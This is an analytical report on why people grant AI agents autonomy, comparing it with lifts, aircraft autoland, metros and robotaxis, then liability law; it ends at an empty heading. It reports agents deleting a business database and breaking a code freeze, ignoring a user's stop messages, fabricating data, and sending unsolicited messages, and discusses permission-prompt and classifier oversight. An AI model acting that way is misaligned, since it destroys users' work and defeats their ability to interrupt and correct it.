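In theory, permission prompts catch every dangerous action, but a user would have to stay alert through about a thousand requests to find each one. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms. Users who click through the prompts are ignoring the alarm, and as a result they rely too much on the agent.

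False alarms also make it hard to tell how much danger an automated check prevents. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to turn off the checks entirely. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in March, a session with 25 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could produce Gusto's figure.

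### Why trust outruns evidence

People quickly come to trust an agent that has succeeded because they seldom ask how much its successes prove. Someone who has watched an agent complete fifty tasks without an error can be 95% confident only that it succeeds on more than 94% of similar tasks. Yue had even weaker evidence. The small inbox she tested the agent on never filled its context window, so she could have kept testing it there for another year without seeing the failure.

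Convenience has a similar effect. Skipping a check saves time every time, while the harm from skipping it is rare and comes all at once. Before the agent deleted anything, Lemkin already had evidence that it had invented data, but he kept going because he was enjoying the work and making progress.

Habit probably wore down the testers as the prompts piled up. An older experiment by Riley, reviewed in Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019) for the American research organisation MITRE, suggests that workload matters too. Students had to sort characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target, and could hand the sorting to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. About 35% of them used it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, although it was no more reliable then. The low use fits the view that people's willingness to delegate limits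 autonomy, but a system that is right half the time at a two-way choice is no better than guessing.

### Do people learn from the losses?

Users may have good reasons for giving agents this much autonomy. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, which may be a better kind of supervision. Most errors also do little lasting harm. A programmer can reverse a bad edit, and fewer than 1% of the actions in Anthropic's API sample looked irreversible. Letting an agent make changes that are easy to undo is sensible, and it probably accounts for much of the unsupervised use in programming.

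Interrupting works only if the user is watching and the agent stops. Yue was watching, but her messages did not stop the agent. Lemkin discovered his loss when he came back to the project. Anthropic presents running agents for hours overnight as a benefit of auto mode, but nobody is there to interrupt them.

It is less clear that people pull back after a loss. Some do, but we shouldn't count on them doing so quickly. SaaStr eventually advised companies to use such tools only for prototypes and non-critical apps, and firms in VentureBeat's surveys planned less autonomy in August than in July. But Lemkin started using Replit again on 19 July, a day after he announced the deletion. On 20 July he tried another freeze, which the agent broke within seconds, but he carried on for a time before concluding that the service wasn't ready for non-technical people who want to build commercial software.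 Riley's students were no less likely to use the automated system after it had failed, and in a follow-up experiment a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the failure.

### Who over-delegates, and on what

The clearest cases involve people who set up an agent on their own accounts and need nobody else's approval. James Wilson, a technology editor at the security show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security (2026) that he thinks many people run OpenClaw on their laptops without isolating it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes a software engineer, Chris Boyd, whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages after he gave it access to iMessage.

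Expertise doesn't reliably protect people. Yue and Boyd had plenty of it, and Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction. Users without expertise have a different problem, because they can't judge the work even when they look at it. *Assistant or Actor?* cites a study in which people who couldn't program often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses, even after researchers warned them that the AI made mistakes.

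People are most likely to over-delegate on long tasks made up of many small steps that each look harmless, and when they move from a trial to something larger. They are more careful when they can see that an action will reach somebody else. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students rated how much they wanted OpenClaw to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 out of 5 for sending an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have stopped before doing so. But the students stated these preferences after a single session, and they might approve emails without reading them after seeing fifty.

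Organisations are generally stricter, because an administrator can set the agent's permissions for everyone. Some companies have banned OpenClaw, and the large wholesalers in PYMNTS's survey only let agents look things up. But organisations can also delegate too much, especially when they reward output. The software firm that He and colleagues studied let the number of code changes no person reviewed grow about ninefold while it pursued a productivity target.

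The willingness view is therefore weakest for individuals and small teams, who give up caution for convenience within weeks. Over-delegation is also hard to explain under the capability view. If reliability determined how much autonomy people grant, they would grant more as agents proved reliable. But Lemkin kept using his agent after he had seen it make things up, and Yue let hers work on an inbox where she had never tested it.

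## How long did permission lag behind capability in earlier automation?

AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years, but older machines provide a longer record of how long people wait before letting a machine work alone. Popular accounts usually measure this lag from the first demonstration, when the machine often did only the easy part of the job, so the lag they report includes years of engineering as well as years of reluctance. Measuring from when the machine could do the whole job is fairer, although that date is harder to determine.

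### Lifts without operators

Passengers could work push-button lifts themselves from the 1890s, but busy office buildings kept lift operators until about 1950. In the WFDD public radio piece *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, the architectural historian Lee Gray says early passengers looked in, walked out and asked where the operator was.

But those early lifts could not have served an office. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by Gray in Elevator World, places them in private houses and small apartment buildings. Passengers opened and closed the doors by hand, and the car answered one call at a time. In 1925, engineers at the lift maker Otis applied for patents on a system that picked up everyone going the same way and brought more cars into service as demand rose. In a later part of the series, Gray (2023) notes that owners typically didn't use the operatorless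 version in high-traffic buildings. That version also lacked powered doors, perhaps because the doors of the time were not safe without an operator watching them. Some buildings employed operators at rush hour and had passengers use the buttons for the rest of the day.

Busy offices still needed automatic control of a whole group of lifts, which could send cars up in the morning and down in the evening. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that its electronic system made self-service lifts practical in such buildings for the first time, and cost only 2½% more to install than lifts with operators. According to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011), the first new office building with self-service lifts opened in Dallas about 1950. Owners therefore gave up operators almost as soon as lifts could do the whole job.

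The quarter-century after 1925 is harder to interpret. Gray thinks the Otis engineers were themselves reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings. But the Archive describes a two-decade lull in office construction in New Orleans, and if other cities built as little, owners had few new buildings in which to try the system.

Money and a strike helped to end elevator operators' jobs. Gray cites a 1927 estimate that running two elevators around the clock took four operators and cost about $4,000 a year. When New York's operators went on strike in 1945, they kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes, according to Gizmodo. In a 1953 clipping in the Pessimists Archive, a union leader argued that operators protected tenants from robbery and murder. But by 1963, the number of operators in New York had fallen to 10,000 from 35,000 in 1950,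 or about 9% a year, according to a union president's estimate in a press report on Realtime1960s. Some women still refused to board an empty car. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes how manufacturers had tried to reassure passengers with recorded voices. Owners went on replacing operators even though some of the fear remained.

### Automatic landing

On 23 August 1937, an Army transport plane landed itself at a field in Ohio, guided by five radio beacons. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Autolanding* calls this the first known successful automatic landing and says that the Army didn't pursue the idea. It dates the first automatic landings on passenger flights to 1965, 28 years later.

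The 1937 aircraft was slow, and it landed at a specially equipped field. After the war, a British government unit developed a more accurate system. In *Blind Landing*, the unit's head, Charnley, described extensive flight tests in all weathers. The system had only one channel, so a single fault could crash the aircraft. Mentour Pilot's *Blind Faith* explains that this risk was acceptable for military aircraft but not for civilian ones.

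British European Airways (BEA), which flew the Trident jet, adopted three autopilot channels, any two of which could outvote and disconnect the third. Suppose each channel fails in one landing out of 10,000. If faults are independent, two channels fail in the same landing about three times in 100 million (3 × 0.0001²), which is below British engineers' target of one in ten million.

Even in 1965 passengers got only part of the automatic landing system. On 3 June the regulator approved the Trident's automatic flare, in which the autopilot raises the nose just before touchdown, and 80 passengers experienced it on 10 June, according to *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a trade journal item. A pilot still steered. Regulators did not certify any airliner to land itself in very low visibility until December 1968. BEA had a strong reason to persist, because fog could effectively close its home airport for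 days.

The makers of automatic landing systems spent most of the 31 years between 1937 and 1968 making them dependable, and needed only a few more years to get approval. Pilots still supervise every automatic airliner landing.

### From three pilots to two

The flight engineer is a clearer example of reluctance to delegate. In 1948 American regulators required one on any airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds, however little the engineer had to do. They replaced that rule in 1965 with one based on workload, and certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967. Yet Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that United Airlines, which received its first 737 in 1968, had to fly its 737s with a crew of three until 1981.

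*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the delay to disputes between airlines and pilots. Arbitrators ruled in 1970 that a third pilot would make United's 737s safer while the aircraft was new, and other airlines followed. In 1971 another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the same aircraft with two pilots, citing its light traffic and fair weather. Pilots at Wien went on strike in 1977 when the airline removed the third crew member. By 1981, all but two airlines flying the 737 used two-person crews.

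This comes close to the test proposed earlier, in which two firms use the same machine for the same task and only one trusts it. Differences in routes explain some of the variation at first, but they can't easily explain why United kept flying with three crew members after most other airlines had stopped. The task force concluded unanimously that a third crew member would not be justified on safety grounds. It also noticed that pilots used to flying in twos tended to think two were as safe as three, while pilots used to flying in threes tended to doubt it.

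The union got the task force through a deal that averted a walkout, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* notes. The task force found against the union, but McLucas and colleagues didn't think the pilots were simply protecting jobs. The pilots argued that crowded skies and unreliable automation could overload a two-person crew, and their union accepted that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary.

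### From two pilots to one

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), concluded that it was not currently possible to show that this would be as safe as flying with two.

They found that the second pilot does several things that no machine yet replaces:

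- **Noticing that the other pilot is ill.** In a simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average. Sensors that track eyes or heart rate are less accurate, especially when the illness is partial.
- **Catching mistakes.** In one simulator session, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error stood until the resting pilot came back.
- **Being available.** A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. The researchers' own simulator tests found no such effect on performance, but few pilots took part.

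Pilots also need the toilet about every two hours, and the study assumed shifts of up to two and a half hours. Capability is incomplete here, since the autopilot can fly the cruise but can't do the rest of the absent pilot's job. The researchers also couldn't estimate how well some of the planned support systems would work, because manufacturers didn't give them the details. Under EASA's approach, a lack of evidence keeps two pilots in place. The researchers also expected little economic benefit unless regulators let pilots work longer shifts.

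EASA had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that before going further, the agency wants new technology that has proved beneficial in normal flights with two pilots. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that anyone could ever manage the risks of a lone pilot. EASA would change its position if the technology improved enough, but IFALPA might not.

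### Driverless metro trains

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations. A staff member still sat in the cab, closed the doors and pressed the buttons to start the train. Lille opened the first fully driverless metro line in 1983, a lag of 15 years.

Driving a train between signals was easier to automate than checking that no one had fallen onto the track or was caught in a door, or helping passengers if a train stopped in a tunnel. Lille dealt with much of this by building walls with sliding doors along its platforms, which is simple on a new line but expensive to add to an old one. Paris opened its first metro line in 1900 and finished converting it to driverless operation only in 2012, after fitting platform doors at every station.

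Old lines therefore waited about three decades after automation could do the whole job. Fear of driverless trains can't explain much of this, because Londoners have ridden the Docklands Light Railway, which has staff on board but no driver in a cab, since 1987. London Underground trains still have drivers. Old tunnels and the cost of rebuilding explain part of the difference, and agreements with drivers probably explain some of the rest.

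### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 comparisons between expert judgement and simple formulas, on questions such as which patients would improve. The formulas did as well or better in all but one. A later review of 136 comparisons found experts clearly better in only eight.

Lenders accepted statistical prediction fairly quickly. They began using statistical credit scores in the late 1950s, and scores were routine in American mortgage lending by the later 1990s. In medicine and psychology, professionals mostly still make the decisions and use formulas only as advice, some 70 years after Paul Meehl's 1954 book comparing clinical and statistical prediction.

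A person still had to collect the information that went into the formulas, and they could miss relevant facts. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight without accounting for the leg he has just broken. But lenders faced the same difficulty. The more important difference is probably that a lender keeps the money it saves and finds out within months or years who has defaulted. A clinician seldom learns how often a formula would have done better, and a wrong prediction mostly harms the patient. The formulas were also only slightly better on average, so each clinician lost little by ignoring them.

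### Robotaxis

In 2015 a Google car carried a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona. California allowed paid driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco in August 2023. As of late 2026, robotaxis carry passengers in a growing number of American and Chinese cities, though most cities have none.

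The 2015 ride showed that the car could handle one chosen trip. Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars that same year, so permission was not the main obstacle there. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, attribute the delay to slow learning. Better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which improved the cars again. But safety limited how far developers could expand in each round, and the process took more than two decades.

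Proving that self-driving cars are safe is slow for the same reason. American drivers cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. By the arithmetic used earlier for test cases, a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo reported about 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel before it opened its driverless service to the public. Arizona accepted the cars with far less evidence than EASA wants before letting a co-pilot sleep.

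Regulators can also withdraw permission quickly. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

### The cases side by side

| Case | First demonstration | Permission | Lag | Lag once the machine could do the whole job | What held it back | What released it |
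|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts in busy offices | 1890s | About 1950 | More than 50 years | Under 25 years, perhaps almost none | Poor handling of crowds, unsafe doors, unease | Group control, wages, the 1945 strike |
| Automatic landing in fog | 1937 | 1968 | 31 years | A few years | No backup if a part failed | Duplicate channels, cost of fog |
| Two pilots on United's 737s | 1967 (certified) | 1981 | 14 years | Up to 14 years | Union opposition, arbitration | Other airlines' record, task force |
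| One pilot in the cruise | Not yet shown | None | Open | Not applicable | No replacement for the second pilot's checks | – |
| Driverless metros, new lines | 1968 | 1983 | 15 years | Almost none | Track and platform safety | Platform doors |
| Driverless metros, old lines | 1968 | 2012 (Paris) | 44 years | About 29 years | Cost of rebuilding, drivers' jobs | Platform doors fitted to old stations |
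| Formulas in lending | 1954 | Late 1950s to 1990s | Up to about 40 years | Unclear | Habit, lack of data | Savings that lenders kept |
| Formulas in clinics | 1954 | Mostly still advisory | Over 70 years | Decades | Professional discretion, little feedback | – |
| Robotaxis | 2015 | 2020 (Phoenix), 2023 (San Francisco) | 5 to 8 years | Short where the law allowed it | Rare hazards, slow proof | More driving, willing states |

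The dates are less exact than they look, especially in the fifth column, which depends on a judgement about when each machine was complete.

### When permission came early

In two other cases, people gave machines autonomy before the machines were dependable enough.

By the 2000s, American trading firms let software buy and sell shares without anyone approving each order, because a person would have been too slow. On 1 August 2012 one of them, Knight Capital, started using new trading code that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth ran an obsolete function that kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The system had emailed staff dozens of error messages before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm survived only because investors rescued it.

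Regulators imposed limits on automated trading mostly after accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading probably played a part. Afterward, regulators added new circuit breakers that halt trading, but they didn't bring back human approval of each trade.

Driver-assistance systems steer and brake, but require the driver to watch the road. Tesla released its version, Autopilot, in 2015. In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his car hit a lorry that neither he nor the system reacted to. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the journey, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. American safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and Autopilot remained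 in use.

Autopilot did not need a regulator's approval as a driver because the human was still officially driving, while robotaxi companies in California needed permission because they openly removed the human. A system can get more autonomy in practice if somebody stays formally responsible, even when that person has stopped paying attention.

### What predicts a long lag

Visible deaths alone don't keep a machine out of use, or Autopilot would have been withdrawn as Cruise's robotaxis were. They matter most when a machine needs approval before it can operate, as in aviation. The regulator can then require proof that the machine is at least as safe as people, which takes years to collect when accidents are very rare.

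To delay automation, an organised workforce also needs something close to a veto. New York's lift operators could bring the city to a halt, but landlords could replace them one building at a time, and the strike gave landlords a reason to do so. United, by contrast, could not fly without its pilots. Metros were also slow to automate because owners had to rebuild old stations first.

Lags were short where the machine's owner bore most of the losses and kept the savings. Lenders could test a credit score on a few thousand loans and drop it if it did badly. A large cost advantage also shortens the lag, and it is decisive when human review would defeat the machine's purpose, as in trading. Easy reversal probably helps too, though none of these cases isolates its effect. There are too few cases to say how much each feature matters, particularly because several tend to occur together, as in aviation,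 which has visible deaths, strong regulators and strong unions.

These cases are also a biased sample. People remember lifts and cockpits because the wait was long or the debate was fierce. Spam filters discard email without the user's approval, but they met little resistance and are rarely discussed, so a list of famous cases will make long lags look more typical than they are. People also forget the machines that never became good enough, which would have provided more examples of justified caution.

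### Which cases agents resemble

Most current uses of AI agents resemble the cases with short lags. Firms don't have to build anything like platform doors first, they can undo most mistakes in code, they bear much of the loss, and no regulator has to approve the agent. Agents share the main feature that led to over-delegation in cars, because a user who clicks "approve" without reading is in much the same position as a driver with his hands off the wheel. They can also repeat a mistake as fast as Knight's software could.

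Agents resemble the slower cases when they are used for work where someone already holds a veto, such as flying aircraft or prescribing drugs. Approval there may be harder to get than it was for the Trident's autopilot. The Trident's designers could rely on its three channels to fail separately, but three copies of one model may all make the same mistake, which a majority vote wouldn't catch. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an agent's track record may come from a model that is no longer in use.

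The same airline could therefore see both patterns. Its refund agent resembles a credit score, because the airline saves the wages, pays for wrong refunds and can audit a sample every week. If the agent became as accurate as the staff, these cases suggest that the airline would stop approving each refund within a few years. To replace one of its pilots with an agent, the airline would have to deal with EASA and the pilots' union, and meet a standard of proof that the manufacturers' own systems have not yet met.

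## How do liability and regulation limit the autonomy agents are given?

The law is one reason an airline could let its agent issue refunds without human approval long before it could replace a pilot. Courts and legislatures determine how the airline, the agent's developer and the passenger share the loss from a mistake, and the airline's share is a large part of *L*, the further loss when a wrong settlement goes through. For some decisions, such as dismissing an employee, legislatures require a person to take part no matter how good the agent is. Website owners can also try to keep out agents that their customers send.

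### Who pays when the software is wrong

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

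Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its representatives told customers, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02.

That decision doesn't settle much. Small-claims rulings don't bind higher courts, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it said protected it. Rivers also found negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win. Interest and fees added only about C$161 to what the airline would have paid by honouring the chatbot's promise, which is too little to justify having an employee check every conversation, though the bad publicity probably cost more.

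Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. If that defence had worked, a firm could have reduced its liability by removing its human reviewers. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had used the defence successfully, so the law mostly confirms what courts were already likely to decide. Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about the AI. The enacted text still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault, so an airline could still blame its supplier.

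Negligence law also gives firms a reason to keep weak checks. An airline whose employee confirms every refund can show a court evidence of care, even if that employee catches almost no mistakes. Such a check was not worth its cost in the earlier calculation, but its value as evidence could change that.

### Strict liability in Europe

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, the claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), it treats software, including cloud services, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

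A manufacturer can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update. Developers keep changing the models inside agents, so this rule gives them a reason to test each new model before customers' agents start using it, and perhaps to restrict what agents may do by default.

The directive would do little for the airline's passengers, however. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but that this liability does not cover lost money. A passenger wrongly refused a refund by the agent would therefore have to rely on other law. Only individuals can claim, and the cover for lost data excludes data used professionally, so someone like Jason Lemkin, whose agent deleted a business database,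 would get nothing under the directive. It is likely to affect agents that control medical devices or household equipment much more than agents that do office work.

The directive's effect will also be uneven at first. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that Ireland had published no draft law, five days before the deadline. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes implementation as well advanced in Germany and at an early stage in Spain. The old rules will apply to older products for about another ten years.

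In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered more of the losses office agents cause. It would have helped people who sue over someone's fault, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between that fault and what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back.

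Italy has adopted its own liability rules for AI, ahead of other countries. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, under which people harmed by an AI system can benefit from a presumption of causation and can claim directly from the liability insurer. A company that sells the same agent across Europe therefore faces different risks in different countries, and may set the agent's permissions to suit the strictest country.

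### Uncertain rules and insurance

Unclear liability can deter a firm from delegating even if the firm would probably never have to pay much. The table shows how the airline's bound for dropping review depends on who pays, assuming a check still costs $20 and catches 80% of errors.

| Arrangement | Loss the airline should count | Drop review above |
|---|---|---|
| The airline pays, and the rules are settled | $1,000 | 97.5% |
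| The airline pays, with a one-in-ten chance that a court makes it pay ten times as much | $1,900 | 98.7% |
| An insurer pays, and charges 30% more than the losses it expects | $1,300 | 98.1% |
| The agent's developer agrees to pay half | $500 | 95% |

With this much legal uncertainty, the agent must roughly halve its error rate before the airline stops checking its work. A large airline would eventually reach that point with better models. The small travel agency described earlier has a harder problem, because one million-dollar error might close it, so insurance helps it most. The agency expects to lose $25 a claim, or $100,000 a year. For a premium of $130,000, it could transfer the risk of ruin to an insurer and stop reviewing claims once the agent reached about 98.1% accuracy. Without insurance, it would have to keep reviewing well past that point.

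But if the premium stayed the same whatever the agency did, it would have little reason to check anything. The insurer therefore has to base the premium on the agent's reliability or require precautions such as human approval for large payments. Insurance speeds up delegation when the insurer can judge the agent, but may slow it down otherwise.

Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies, while others are selling cover for it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. Armilla, an insurance start-up, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than the insurer's initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence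 Underwriting Company published a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and ties its insurance to it. Such standards could help insurers judge an agent's risk, as a driving record does for a motorist, but only until the developer replaces the model. Insurers also face the risk that thousands of customers who use the same model could all claim at once.

Clear liability rules encourage delegation only if they put the loss on someone who can bear it. Since 1970, American law has capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges at $50. The cap probably made people more willing to enter card numbers on websites, and it gave banks a reason to build good fraud detection. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan holds customers responsible for losses their own AI agents cause. That rule is just as clear, but it gives a cautious customer a good reason not to let an agent spend money.

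### Decisions that need a person

Some laws require a person to be involved in a decision however small the expected loss. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents or if a law permits it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. An airline could probably let its agent decide most refunds, since a dispute over $200 rarely affects someone as much as losing a job or a loan.

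Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect employment, education, essential services or policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits and override or stop them. Except for some uses of biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to approve each output, so the human's role is closer to Feng and colleagues' observer than to their approver. Mondaq reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the airline's refund agent anyway.

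California has gone further on dismissals with SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, from 1 July 2027 an employer that relies "primarily" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker must have a person corroborate the decision, using the information behind the system's output or other evidence such as witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate it, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied on the system and whom to contact about it. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to fire someone.

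A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to what he called "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools. Lawmakers therefore require a human for fewer decisions than they first proposed, which is some evidence that pressure from businesses limits this kind of rule.

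A human who is required to approve decisions may not exercise much judgement. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a manager who has to confirm fifty dismissals in an afternoon may do no better. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's dismissals of several drivers was little more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. That year, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

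These rulings make it harder for a company to comply by adding a clerk at the end of the process. Legislators have tried to prevent this in advance. California, for example, requires corroboration, and Italy requires qualified staff to review AI output before the police act on it against anyone, and to document the review. But paperwork can become routine too. Regulators could learn more by inserting some wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers, than by counting how often reviewers reject the AI's advice.

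### Websites that refuse agents

Even when a customer fully trusts an agent, a shop may refuse to serve it. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this, and sued in November 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, but the order did not take effect while Perplexity appealed (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

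On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping assistant. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents can legally access online platforms for their users.

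The judges kept the ruling narrow. It might not protect a product whose developer's servers contact a website directly, and the judges noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. An earlier case suggests that such terms may be an effective way to restrict access. The data company hiQ successfully resisted LinkedIn's claim under the anti-hacking law, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages.

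The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December, a judge narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

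Amazon's dispute with Meta and Perplexity over shopping agents is some of the clearest evidence for the willingness view, because a more reliable agent would not resolve it. On security, Amazon complains that Meta's agent, Muse, doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that whatever users share goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. Amazon also has commercial objections. It told a reporter that agents bypass the personalised pages it shows shoppers, and Perplexity says that Amazon wants customers to see its advertising. Better agents would make the commercial objections stronger, since more people would use them. Amazon might give way if Perplexity or Meta paid it, or if shoppers moved to stores that accept agents.

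Amazon compares its position to that of airlines, which can decide whether online travel agencies may sell their tickets. An airline could likewise refuse refund claims from passengers' agents, and might want to if agents made filing so easy that everyone did it. Passengers could also take on legal risk by using an agent. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if they, not the company, are the ones entering the site.

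### How much difference the law has made

There is little direct evidence of how much liability and regulation change the autonomy people give agents, partly because most of these rules are new or not yet in force. Firms may be preparing early, but a California law that starts in 2027 and European duties that start even later can't explain much of the restraint firms reported in surveys this summer.

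The older rules allow only rough comparisons. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* cites a 2025 OECD survey, which asked managers about software that automates parts of their job. In the US, 90% had at least one such tool, compared with 79% across Europe and 40% in Japan. The GDPR may explain some of the gap between the US and Europe. But Japan has no equivalent of Article 22 and far fewer of its managers had these tools, so something other than law must matter a good deal. The survey also counted tools that only inform a manager, so it gives little indication of how many make the decision.

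Robotaxis provide a better comparison because Waymo used similar technology under different rules. It opened its driverless service near Phoenix in 2020 but could not offer paid rides around the clock in San Francisco until 2023. Arizona's looser rules probably account for part of that difference, though San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive.

California's dismissal law could provide a cleaner test from July 2027. Researchers could compare how often managers overrule automated recommendations in California and in states without such a law, and check whether Californian employers stop using the tools. Large employers may apply the same policy everywhere, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is.

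## How do unions and professional licensing keep humans in the job?

Unions and professional licences protect particular jobs, whereas California's dismissal law applies whatever job the worker does. A union can win a contract that limits which machines an employer may use, and its members can strike if the employer won't agree to one. Licensing laws make it illegal to do certain work without a licence, so even a very reliable agent can't lawfully do that work alone.

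### The dockworkers' contract

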